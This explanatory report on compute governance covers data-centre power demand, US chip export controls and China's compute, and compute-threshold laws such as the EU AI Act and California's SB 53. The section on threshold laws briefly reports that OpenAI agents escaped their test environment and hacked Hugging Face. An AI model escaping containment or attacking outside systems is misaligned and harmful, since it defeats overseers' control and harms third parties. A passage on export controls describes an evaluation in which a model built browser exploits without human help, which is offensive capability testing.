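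Recent evidence favours the IEA's figures for total use, though it covers only a short period. Data-centre consumption rose 17% in 2025, as the agency had projected. Consumption at AI-focused sites rose 50%, so total growth is likely to speed up as AI's share increases. The upper end of an earlier IEA forecast looks too high. In January 2024 the agency said that data centres and cryptocurrency mining together could use more than 1,000 TWh by 2026, but data centres used less than half of that in 2025, and mining uses far less than the remainder.

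Some large estimates of data centres' electricity demand come from adding up applications to build. The IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* reports that 140 proposed data centres in Britain could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand. Many of them will never be built. Using satellite tracking, the IEA found that only about a fifth of American projects planning to generate their own power from gas had begun clearing land or building.

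Longer-term forecasts vary widely. The IEA's 2025 cases for 2035 range from about 700 TWh, if adoption is slow, to more than 1,700 TWh. The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but people are moving to tasks such as video generation and agentic work, which can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. Nobody knows which effect will be larger. According to FlowingData (2025), the Lawrence Berkeley researchers complained that companies disclose too little for anyone to make reasonable projections.

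### What could slow growth before 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI compared four possible limits on training runs: power, chip production, training data, and delays in moving data between chips. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power and chips were the tightest limits. If the largest run grows fivefold a year from Grok 4, it will reach that size in early 2029, so either the trend will slow before the end of the decade or the 2024 estimate was too cautious.

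Ostrovsky expects that training a frontier model could take 10 GW of power by 2030. The largest power plant in the United States can generate about 7 GW. Developers could get around this limit by spreading a training run over several sites linked by fibre-optic cable.

Ostrovsky thinks America will probably supply the power, because electricity is cheap compared with chips and companies will pay for it. xAI opened a 140 MW data centre in 122 days by bringing in gas turbines. The grid also has spare capacity most of the time, because it has to be big enough for the few hours a year when demand peaks. If data centres partly shut down during those hours, cutting their annual consumption by 0.25%, the grid could accommodate another 76 GW of demand. Developers have so far been reluctant to do this, because training needs a steady supply.

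The IEA is more doubtful about gas. A data centre without a grid connection needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in load. Orders for turbines rose 70% in 2025, and manufacturers can't keep up. The IEA expects on-site gas plants to supply 15 to 27 GW of data-centre power by 2030, which would be a modest part of what Ostrovsky's trend requires.

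Money may also run short. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total grew more slowly, so its share rose each year. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and grow a third faster than the total. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five, when they could grow only about as fast as the industry.

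Keeping training compute growing fourfold a year from that point would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, even with better chips. Epoch AI suggests that this spending could be perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, nearly 1% of the world's output. Doubling it annually would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy. Otherwise, training compute would still grow as chips improve and accumulate, but more slowly than it has since 2020.

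### Permits, grid connections and moratoria

Governments already decide where companies may build data centres and when they can connect to the grid, and they could use the same powers to slow AI. Most of the relevant sites are in a few places, and 72% of the computing capacity sold since 2022 went to the United States. A large data centre takes one to two years to build, so regulators would know about it long before anyone trained a model there.

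Outsiders can also see much of this construction. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled public data on more than 500 systems but captured only 10–20% of existing capacity. By September 2026, Epoch AI was using satellite images and permits to track 86 sites, which it estimates hold 44% of the world's AI compute. The other 56% includes many smaller sites where a 35 MW training run would fit easily.

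Some places have stopped data-centre construction, though not because of AI's dangers. Singapore paused approvals for new data centres in 2019, mainly because they used so much electricity, and resumed them in 2022 with efficiency conditions. Ireland's grid operator stopped offering new connections around Dublin. These measures worked locally, but many developers who could not build in Singapore went to Johor, across the border in Malaysia. The IEA now describes Singapore and southern Malaysia as a regional hub, and expects data-centre demand in Southeast Asia to more than double by 2030.

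A moratorium in a country as large as the United States would be harder to avoid. It would have to cover privately generated power, or developers would buy more turbines. Existing data centres would also keep running, and their owners could install more efficient chips and adopt better algorithms. If computation per watt kept improving by 40% a year and algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a developer with a fixed amount of power could raise its effective compute about fourfold a year. This is an upper limit, because the developer would have to replace all its chips every year to reach it, but it shows that a freeze on power alone might do little.

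Public opposition to data centres mostly concerns bills and pollution. In the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, wholesale electricity prices were 76% higher in early 2026 than a year before, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply in parts of Memphis after xAI installed gas turbines there. Governments can address these complaints by making developers pay for new power lines and fit pollution controls. A company willing to spend $35 billion on a campus would probably accept these rules, which would then do almost nothing to slow AI.

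Stricter limits would affect many users who pose no danger. At the end of 2025, the five largest frontier developers had less than half of the world's working AI chips, and data centres also serve banks, hospitals and ordinary websites. A developer with less electricity could also choose what to cut. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and customers, so if it lost a quarter of the total, it could halve the compute for either one and leave the other unchanged. A company that believed it was in a race might well protect its research.

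Electricity use alone would be a poor way to tell whether an AI data centre is training models or running them. AI data centres have a distinctive pattern of demand, which repeatedly swings by more than half of a site's rated capacity within a second, but the IEA attributes these swings to both training and running models.

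## Restricting access to chips

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. These export controls are the largest attempt so far to limit an input to AI, so they are the best evidence of what such a limit can do. Their aim is to keep Chinese companies and China's military behind in AI, which is narrower than making AI safe, and they don't limit what American developers build.

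### What the rules cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, rates chips by total processing performance (TPP). This is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers or 2,000 trillion on 8-bit ones, so its TPP is about 16,000 in either format. The main limit for China is 4,800, just low enough to cover the A100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2020. BIS also controls high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced chipmaking equipment, especially the lithography machines that print circuits.

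The first rules were easy to get around. BIS restricted a chip only if it was fast and could exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections and sold China the A800 and H800, which did arithmetic about as fast as the originals. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that Chinese customers bought about 237,000 of them in a year. After BIS tightened the rule, Nvidia designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but plenty of fast memory. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s. Their combined arithmetic speed equals that of only 224,000 H100s, but an H20 is arguably better than an H100 for running a finished model.

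| Date | American decision | What Chinese companies could still get |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on fast chips with fast connections, and on chipmaking equipment | A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | Stricter limits on arithmetic speed | H20 |
| December 2024 | Controls on HBM | More than 10 million stacks already stockpiled |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: licensing in tiers for the whole world, and controls on some model weights | BIS announced in May that it would not enforce the rule |
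| April 2025 | Halt to H20 sales | Sales allowed again three months later |
| December 2025 | Permission to sell the H200, with 25% of the price going to the US government | H200, subject to licences |
| November 2026 | Controls on renting chips abroad, and formal withdrawal of most of the Diffusion Rule | Smaller amounts of rented compute |

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they could not import. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November closes much of this route. Exporters now need a licence if they know a data centre will use their chips to provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Most sales of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,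 Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because American officials think buyers there are unusually likely to pass them on. The rule's stated purpose is to make it harder for companies from the embargoed countries "to train advanced SI models", according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the rule's term for AI.

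The limit of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 750 H100s. At a third of their peak speed, these would perform about 6 × 10^24 FLOP in nine months and take more than 12 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The limit applies to each data centre, or to each group of data centres that work as one, so a company could rent slightly less than the limit in many separate places. It could serve customers and run small experiments this way, but it would struggle to pretrain a large model.

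Direct sales of American AI chips to China have depended on the Chinese government as well as the American one. In July 2026 a senior American official told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of Nvidia's H200 to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that in August China approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent under case-by-case import licences. Most of the chips that the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside mainland China.

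Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter, then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The quarter's sales come to about 85,000 chips at Epoch AI's assumed average Hopper price of $28,200.

### How much compute China has

About 10% of the computing capacity that chipmakers have sold since 2022 went to China, compared with 72% to the United States, Bogaart and colleagues report. ChinaTalk's estimate also includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad:

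| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The chips inside China come to 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 9% of the 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025. This is close to the 10% figure, but the match is weaker evidence because ChinaTalk takes many of its numbers from Epoch AI. Rented chips raise the share to 14%. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies probably can't use the rented chips for large training runs because of delays in sending data to and from China. But most data in a training run moves between chips in the same data centre, so distance from China should matter little.

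Estimates of smuggling are the least precise. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in the 15 months to June 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion going to China. Stewart (2026), in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, describes the gap of just over $3 billion as consistent with smuggling but not proof of it. At the recorded prices of $80,000 to $150,000 a server, the gap would amount to 21,000 to 40,000 servers. Some of these may have been shipped legally, because customs offices can record the same shipment differently if it passes through a third country, and Nvidia could legally sell its H20 chip to China for most of those months.

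The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 17,500 to 780,000. ChinaTalk raised its 2025 estimate from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after news broke of a single alleged plot to divert $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a company under scrutiny in Washington. Some of those chips may also have reached China.

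Chinese data centres are also much smaller than the largest American ones. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and Huawei's chip sales to estimate that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Only two of the other Chinese sites it reviews are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

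### How far behind Chinese models are

The best Chinese models are closer to their American rivals than these figures suggest. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, take to match scores that closed models have already achieved. On 3 December 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model on the index Raschka used, was 93 days behind. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) reports similar lags on other general measures, with about four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index and 4.4 months on METR's tests of how long a task a model can complete. At that lag, the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open ones can. In cybersecurity the gap is wider, at six to seven months according to Epoch AI in October 2026.

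All these comparisons use models that the public can try, but the leading American companies have stronger ones that they have not released. The results also depend on the choice of test. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that each benchmark is useful only for models from a particular era, so it is a mistake to judge models from all years on one fixed set of benchmarks. For example, if all the leading models score close to 100% on an old test, their scores can't show how far apart they are.

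### How a large compute gap can leave a small capability gap

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, describes two effects of cheaper chips and better algorithms. More developers can afford to train a model with a given ability (the access effect), and every developer can train a better model with the compute it already has (the performance effect). Developers with the most compute therefore tend to reach new abilities first, and others reach them later, when those abilities require less compute.

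A simple formula shows how long "later" might be. If two developers have equally good algorithms, then:

lag in years = ln(R) / ln(g)

The leader's head start in years is ln(R)/ln(g), where R is the leader's training compute divided by the follower's, and g is the factor by which the follower's effective compute grows each year. If algorithms improve threefold a year and the follower's training compute grows 2.5-fold, g is 7.5. A leader with ten times as much compute would then be 1.14 years ahead. Halving the follower's compute would add about four months.

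The United States has about seven times as much compute as China. If US training runs also used seven times as much compute as Chinese ones, the formula would predict that Chinese models are about a year behind. The measured lag is three to seven months, which corresponds to US training runs using only 1.7 to 3.2 times as much compute.

The lag is smaller partly because a single training run needs only a small part of a country's compute. At a third of their peak speed, the chips at Horinger could perform 10^26 FLOP in about six weeks, and most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models were trained with less than that. The real speed is probably lower, because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, but even at a sixth of peak speed the run would take only about three months.

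American companies also need far more chips to serve their customers. Stewart reports that six leading Chinese AI companies together have annualised revenue of about $11 billion, compared with $105 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. Some Chinese developers therefore spend little on inference. Z.ai, for example, spent about 20 times as much on R&D compute as on inference in the first half of 2025.

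A follower can also avoid some of the leader's research costs, because it can copy successful methods once they become known without paying for the experiments that failed. If the accusations of distillation are true, Chinese companies have gained some of the benefit of American training runs too.

The access effect matters most for dangers that depend on how capable a model is, whether or not a better one exists. In an offline test, Epoch AI had GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, attack six recent versions of the Firefox browser. The model studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and built web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 and needed no human help, though Epoch AI couldn't repeat the result with Google's Chrome. American models may be months ahead of GLM 5.3, but that lead protects people with out-of-date browsers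 only if defenders have already used the stronger models to find and fix the flaws.

Pilz, Heim and Brown also conclude that because large developers usually find new abilities first, they can test for dangers and warn governments, which then have some time to prepare before the abilities spread. That time may be getting shorter. According to Stewart, the cost of using AI at a fixed level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year over the past three years. This cost can fall for reasons other than better training methods, but the drop means that people who could not afford a given ability last year often can now.

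### What would have happened without the controls

Nobody knows how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls, so none of these gaps measures their effect. A three-month lag could mean that the controls did almost nothing, or that they stopped Chinese companies from overtaking their rivals. The compute gap is also ambiguous, because American developers earn far more and would probably have bought more chips anyway, and because in 2026 China itself kept out some chips that the US government would have let it buy.

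Having plenty of chips doesn't guarantee a leading model. Export controls don't limit how many chips Amazon can use in the United States, yet Raschka finds that its Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, almost twice as far behind as China's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The controls have never been a complete ban. Chinese companies could legally buy chips nearly as good as the best until late 2023, and could rent better ones abroad until November 2026. The models Raschka compared in early December were trained too early for the new rule on renting to have affected them. A stricter policy might have produced a larger gap, or might have pushed Chinese companies to economise on compute sooner.

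DeepSeek's experience is more direct evidence that shortages hamper developers. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. It predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, and will accept higher costs when they can't get them.

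### The case that controls buy time

The strongest evidence that the controls work is Huawei's low production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. By that measure, Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

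Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is slower at arithmetic than the earlier Ascend 910C. The 910C has about three-quarters of the speed of Nvidia's H100, and the 950 has about half. Many of the 910C's logic dies (pieces of silicon) reportedly came from TSMC. For the 950, Huawei depends much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, which has no access to the most advanced lithography machines. SMIC's best process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. Huawei probably made the 950's dies smaller because large ones are more likely to contain a defect.

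Memory is an even tighter limit for now. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 750,000 will use a slower type of memory, and the rest will rely on foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. If smugglers supplied ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories, which Epoch AI considers implausible, Huawei would reach only 11%.

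Relaxing the chip controls could therefore make a large difference. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. By ChinaTalk's estimate, those chips would also roughly double the total compute that Chinese companies can use. If their training runs doubled in size as a result, the formula above suggests that they would close the gap by about four months. The third-quarter figure implies that actual sales were only about 3% of three million chips.

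### The case that controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Huang had an obvious commercial interest, but critics of the controls also have a serious argument about software. Nvidia's software is good partly because leading developers have spent years finding its faults. Epoch AI thinks the controls could give Huawei the same advantage, because Chinese developers who can't get Nvidia chips have to get Huawei's working, and they may share more of what they learn than American companies do. Epoch AI sees only the beginnings of this so far.

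Chinese companies already report some successes with domestic chips. Iluvatar CoreX says its Tiangai 300 chip outperformed Nvidia's H200 on selected measures, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026). The food delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible. If those chips were about half as fast as an H100, the cluster would equal 25,000 H100s, which is Nesov's guess for the hardware behind the Claude Opus 4 series. Both companies have a reason to promote Chinese chips, and their results are weak evidence of how many chips China can make.

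Chinese chipmakers have plenty of customers. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips worldwide because it can't meet demand at home. China was also trying to build its own chip industry long before 2022, so the controls didn't cause all of its investment, though they probably increased it by making foreign supply unreliable. Whether the extra money produces many more chips depends mostly on the controls on equipment and memory. If the US kept the ban on chips but let China buy the best chipmaking machines, Chinese manufacturers would have a protected market and the means to supply it.

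Even with those controls, China's output of AI chips will probably grow substantially. Epoch AI calculates that, in an optimistic case, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be at most 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but 60% to 90% of all the AI computing power that chipmakers worldwide had sold by the end of 2025. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, achieving the same result in 2030 will take about one-eightieth of the computing power it takes in 2026.

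## Laws that apply above a compute threshold

Under a compute threshold, developers who use more than a stated amount of computation to train a model have legal duties, such as notifying a regulator, testing the model for dangerous abilities and reporting accidents. Unlike export controls, which limit who can get chips, a threshold doesn't forbid anything by itself. A company may train a model with a hundred times the stated amount if it carries out the duties.

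A developer can work out from its plans whether a model will exceed the threshold. It then tests the model to help decide which safeguards are needed. If a model above the threshold proves harmless, the developer has wasted some time and money, but a dangerous model below the threshold may never be tested.

### The main laws

The European Union's AI Act has the lowest threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). It has two weeks to notify the Commission after learning that a model has exceeded the threshold or will do so. A provider can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission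 can designate a model below it as posing such risk because of its abilities or number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold, unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers training models with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 would have exceeded this lower threshold, but the first Evo would not have. Companies also had to report any computing cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s, whatever they used it for. The Commerce Department could revise these figures. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

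California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold, and a "large frontier developer" as one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the National Law Review. Large ones must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally.

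The California legislature weakened SB 53 before passing it. According to an Assembly committee analysis, lawmakers raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. The Department of Technology now reviews the definitions every year, but can only recommend that the legislature change them.

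New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that first passed the legislature covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute to train, as well as some models distilled from them. Later amendments brought the act's definitions and duties close to California's. The act requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and gives oversight to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The compute threshold is in the statute, so the legislature would have to change it.

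| Law | Threshold (operations) | How the figure can change | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | European Commission decision, subject to objection | Duties since August 2025; Commission can impose fines since August 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | Commerce Department decision | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | New state law, after yearly recommendations | In force since January 2026 |
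| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | New state law | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that resemble what companies already do became law. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about risks for lawmakers to use later. By that standard, a threshold law can work even if it stops no one from building a model.

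The law may not produce that evidence even when it covers a developer. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state did not consider the incident serious enough for mandatory reporting under SB 53. The law's definition of a critical safety incident includes a loss of control that causes death or injury. Lowering the compute threshold would not have made the incident reportable.

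### What counts towards the total

SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The EU Act's explanatory text, as Heim and Koessler quote it, includes everything intended to improve a model before deployment, such as pretraining, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. Executive Order 14110 didn't specify which stages to count.

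Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pretraining compute toward a threshold. They argue that scaling laws relate a model's ability to its pretraining compute, and that if fine-tuning counted, developers would have to keep recalculating the total because they fine-tune the same model many times. Heim and Koessler also expected later training to add little to the total. It usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and apart from one small robotics model, they knew of no case above about 14%.

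The growth of reinforcement learning has weakened this last argument. Nesov's guesses for the Claude Opus 4 series imply that generating ten trillion tokens of attempts and learning from all of them would raise the total from 7.3 × 10^25 to 1.09 × 10^26 FLOP, just above California's threshold. The model would remain well below the threshold by Heim and Koessler's method.

Updates can also take a model over the threshold, because SB 53 adds the developer's later training to that of the base model.

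Distillation can improve a model's abilities substantially while adding little to its compute total. Generating ten billion tokens with a 450-billion-parameter teacher model takes about 9 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the EU threshold. Even if the student model's developer counts this as synthetic data generation, the total excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

None of these laws counts the inference compute that customers use after release. Since extra inference can make up for some training, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with well over 10^25 on some tasks while staying below the EU threshold. A law could count expected inference too, but the developer would have to predict how customers will use the model. A developer that publishes the weights won't know how much inference users run.

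### How many models exceed the thresholds

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will exceed each threshold. In April 2025 there were about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and 2 above 10^26. The forecast for the end of 2028 is 103 to 306 models above 10^25 (median 165) and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (median 81). The number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest training run should stay much steadier, with a median of 14 to 16 a year and a range of 6 to 35. All ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

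Kumar and Manning start with the total compute used for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assume that 40% of it goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divide this training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest one accounted for 90% of training compute. The largest run's share of all training compute is hard to predict, so they allow anything from 5% to 50%.

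A simple formula shows why the fixed thresholds catch more models each year. In the historical data, the share of compute spent on models up to a given size is roughly proportional to that size. That implies:

models above the threshold each year ≈ ln(M/X) / s

If the largest training run of the year takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP, like Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and uses 15% of all training compute that year, about 26 new models a year exceed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the largest run then grows fivefold and its share stays the same, the number rises to 37. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run covers 15 models in both cases, because the largest run is always ten times the threshold.

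| Threshold | Models a year, largest run 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Largest run 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP | Largest run recorded as 5 × 10^26, but all estimates three times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 26 | 37 | 19 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 11 | 21 | 3 |
| A tenth of the largest run | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The last column shows how errors in compute estimates affect the count. Many models are close to 10^26, so a threefold overestimate can raise the count from 3 to 11. The relative threshold is unaffected if every estimate is wrong by the same factor, but an error in the estimate for the largest run alone would move it.

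Epoch AI's 2025 projection has the same weakness. Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (about 10 to 80 across its less and more aggressive scenarios) and more than 200 by 2030 (61 to 528). Outsiders still can't count the models above 10^26 FLOP accurately. Epoch AI's likely range for Claude Opus 4's training compute spans the threshold, and McCandlish's disclosure suggests that a count based on the trend in training compute will be too high.

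Other gaps in the data make the counts too low. Epoch AI includes only notable models in its counts. It found at least 324 models that had probably exceeded 10^23 FLOP, of which 156 were notable. The counts also omit models that companies train but never announce, although SB 53 applies as soon as training starts.

The number of models above a threshold also differs from the number the law covers. Kumar and Manning note that European and American rules would not apply to a model available only in China, and that image and video generators may not qualify as general-purpose AI under the EU Act. But companies that modify existing models might also have duties. The Commission's 2025 guidelines limit these duties mainly to modifications that use more than a third of the original model's training compute.

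A regulator needs enough staff to handle this many models. If examining each model above 10^25 FLOP took five people three months, 15 models a year would require about 19 full-time staff, and 37 would require about 46. Companies would do much of the testing, but someone would have to check their results.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler think compute is the best available way to select models for closer examination. A developer can estimate it before training starts, while the authorities still have time to prepare. It is easy to calculate, and a cloud company can check roughly how much a customer used without seeing the model. A high threshold also spares small companies, because large amounts of compute are expensive.

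They accept that compute is a crude measure of risk, so they would use it to decide which models to test and base most decisions about safeguards on the results. Where a law requires precautions based on compute alone, developers should be able to drop them later if they prove unnecessary.

Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's research laboratory, disputes that compute can reliably identify which models to regulate. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Small models often outperform much bigger ones from a year or two earlier. For example, Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat the 180-billion-parameter Falcon with about a fifth of the training compute. She also objects that governments have not explained why danger should begin at 10^25 or 10^26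 operations. She prefers thresholds that are updated as the field changes and that combine compute with other measures.

Heim and Koessler reply that better algorithms reduce the required compute gradually, which gives regulators time to adjust. But the adjustments would have to be large. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since Biden signed his order in October 2023, a result that took 10^26 FLOP then takes about 3 × 10^24 now. A threshold meant to catch the same abilities would have had to fall about 30-fold in a little over three years, to below the EU's 10^25. California has kept its threshold at 10^26, and the EU has not changed its threshold either.

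Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise a threshold. Models trained with a given amount of compute may prove safe, or society may get better at dealing with attacks. As compute gets cheaper, more small developers cross a fixed threshold, which makes the rules more burdensome and more expensive to enforce. Lowering the threshold as algorithms become more efficient would bring in still more of them.

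The objection about efficient models is stronger now than in 2024, because reinforcement learning, distillation and longer reasoning have weakened the link between pretraining compute and ability. Heim and Koessler expected other measures to become more important if this happened. They also thought compute thresholds were hard to evade, since using less compute generally makes a model worse. That is still true for a developer that keeps its methods unchanged, but one with access to a stronger model's outputs can train its own model on them.

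Regulators still have reason to use a compute threshold despite Hooker's criticism. A developer can't test a model's abilities before training it, and unusually large training runs deserve attention because nobody has seen what a model of that size can do. The main weakness of a compute threshold is that it gives regulators little information about the models below it.

### The dispute over 10^25 and 10^26

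Anthropic has argued since June 2026 that the threshold for large developers should be 10^25 FLOP. In December, McCandlish disclosed that most of the year's Claude models were below 10^26 FLOP. This strengthened the argument, because some of those models had advanced the frontier.

SB 53 could still apply to Anthropic. The law's duties to publish a risk plan and report on internal models depend on whether a company has trained any model above the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and Nesov thinks Mythos and Fable both exceed it. Transparency reports are required only for individual models above the threshold, so a company could legally release a powerful model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP without one. A competitor that kept every model below the threshold would not count as a frontier developer, regardless of its revenue.

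David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would burden smaller companies. Renting the chips for a training run that size costs about $14 million, a tenth as much as for 10^26 FLOP, so many more companies can afford it. If California lowered SB 53's threshold to that level and changed nothing else, those companies would have to publish transparency reports, because that requirement applies regardless of revenue.

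The objection is much weaker against Anthropic's proposal, which would apply the lower figure only to large developers. A company with $500 million in revenue can afford to write a risk plan. Sacks's concern applies more to the EU threshold, which has no revenue test, although the Commission can release a provider from the extra duties if the provider shows that its model doesn't pose systemic risk.

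A lower threshold would also leave out some capable models. Moonshot's Kimi K2, which has about 32 billion active parameters, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain, less than a third of the EU threshold. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would offset only about two years of progress.

McCandlish cited an official California review of the SB 53 threshold, probably *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a November report by the state's Government Operations Agency. The Department of Technology's first yearly review is due by 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* listed no completed review in August 2026. The law requires the department to consider how early and easily developers can tell whether they are covered, and whether outsiders can check this.

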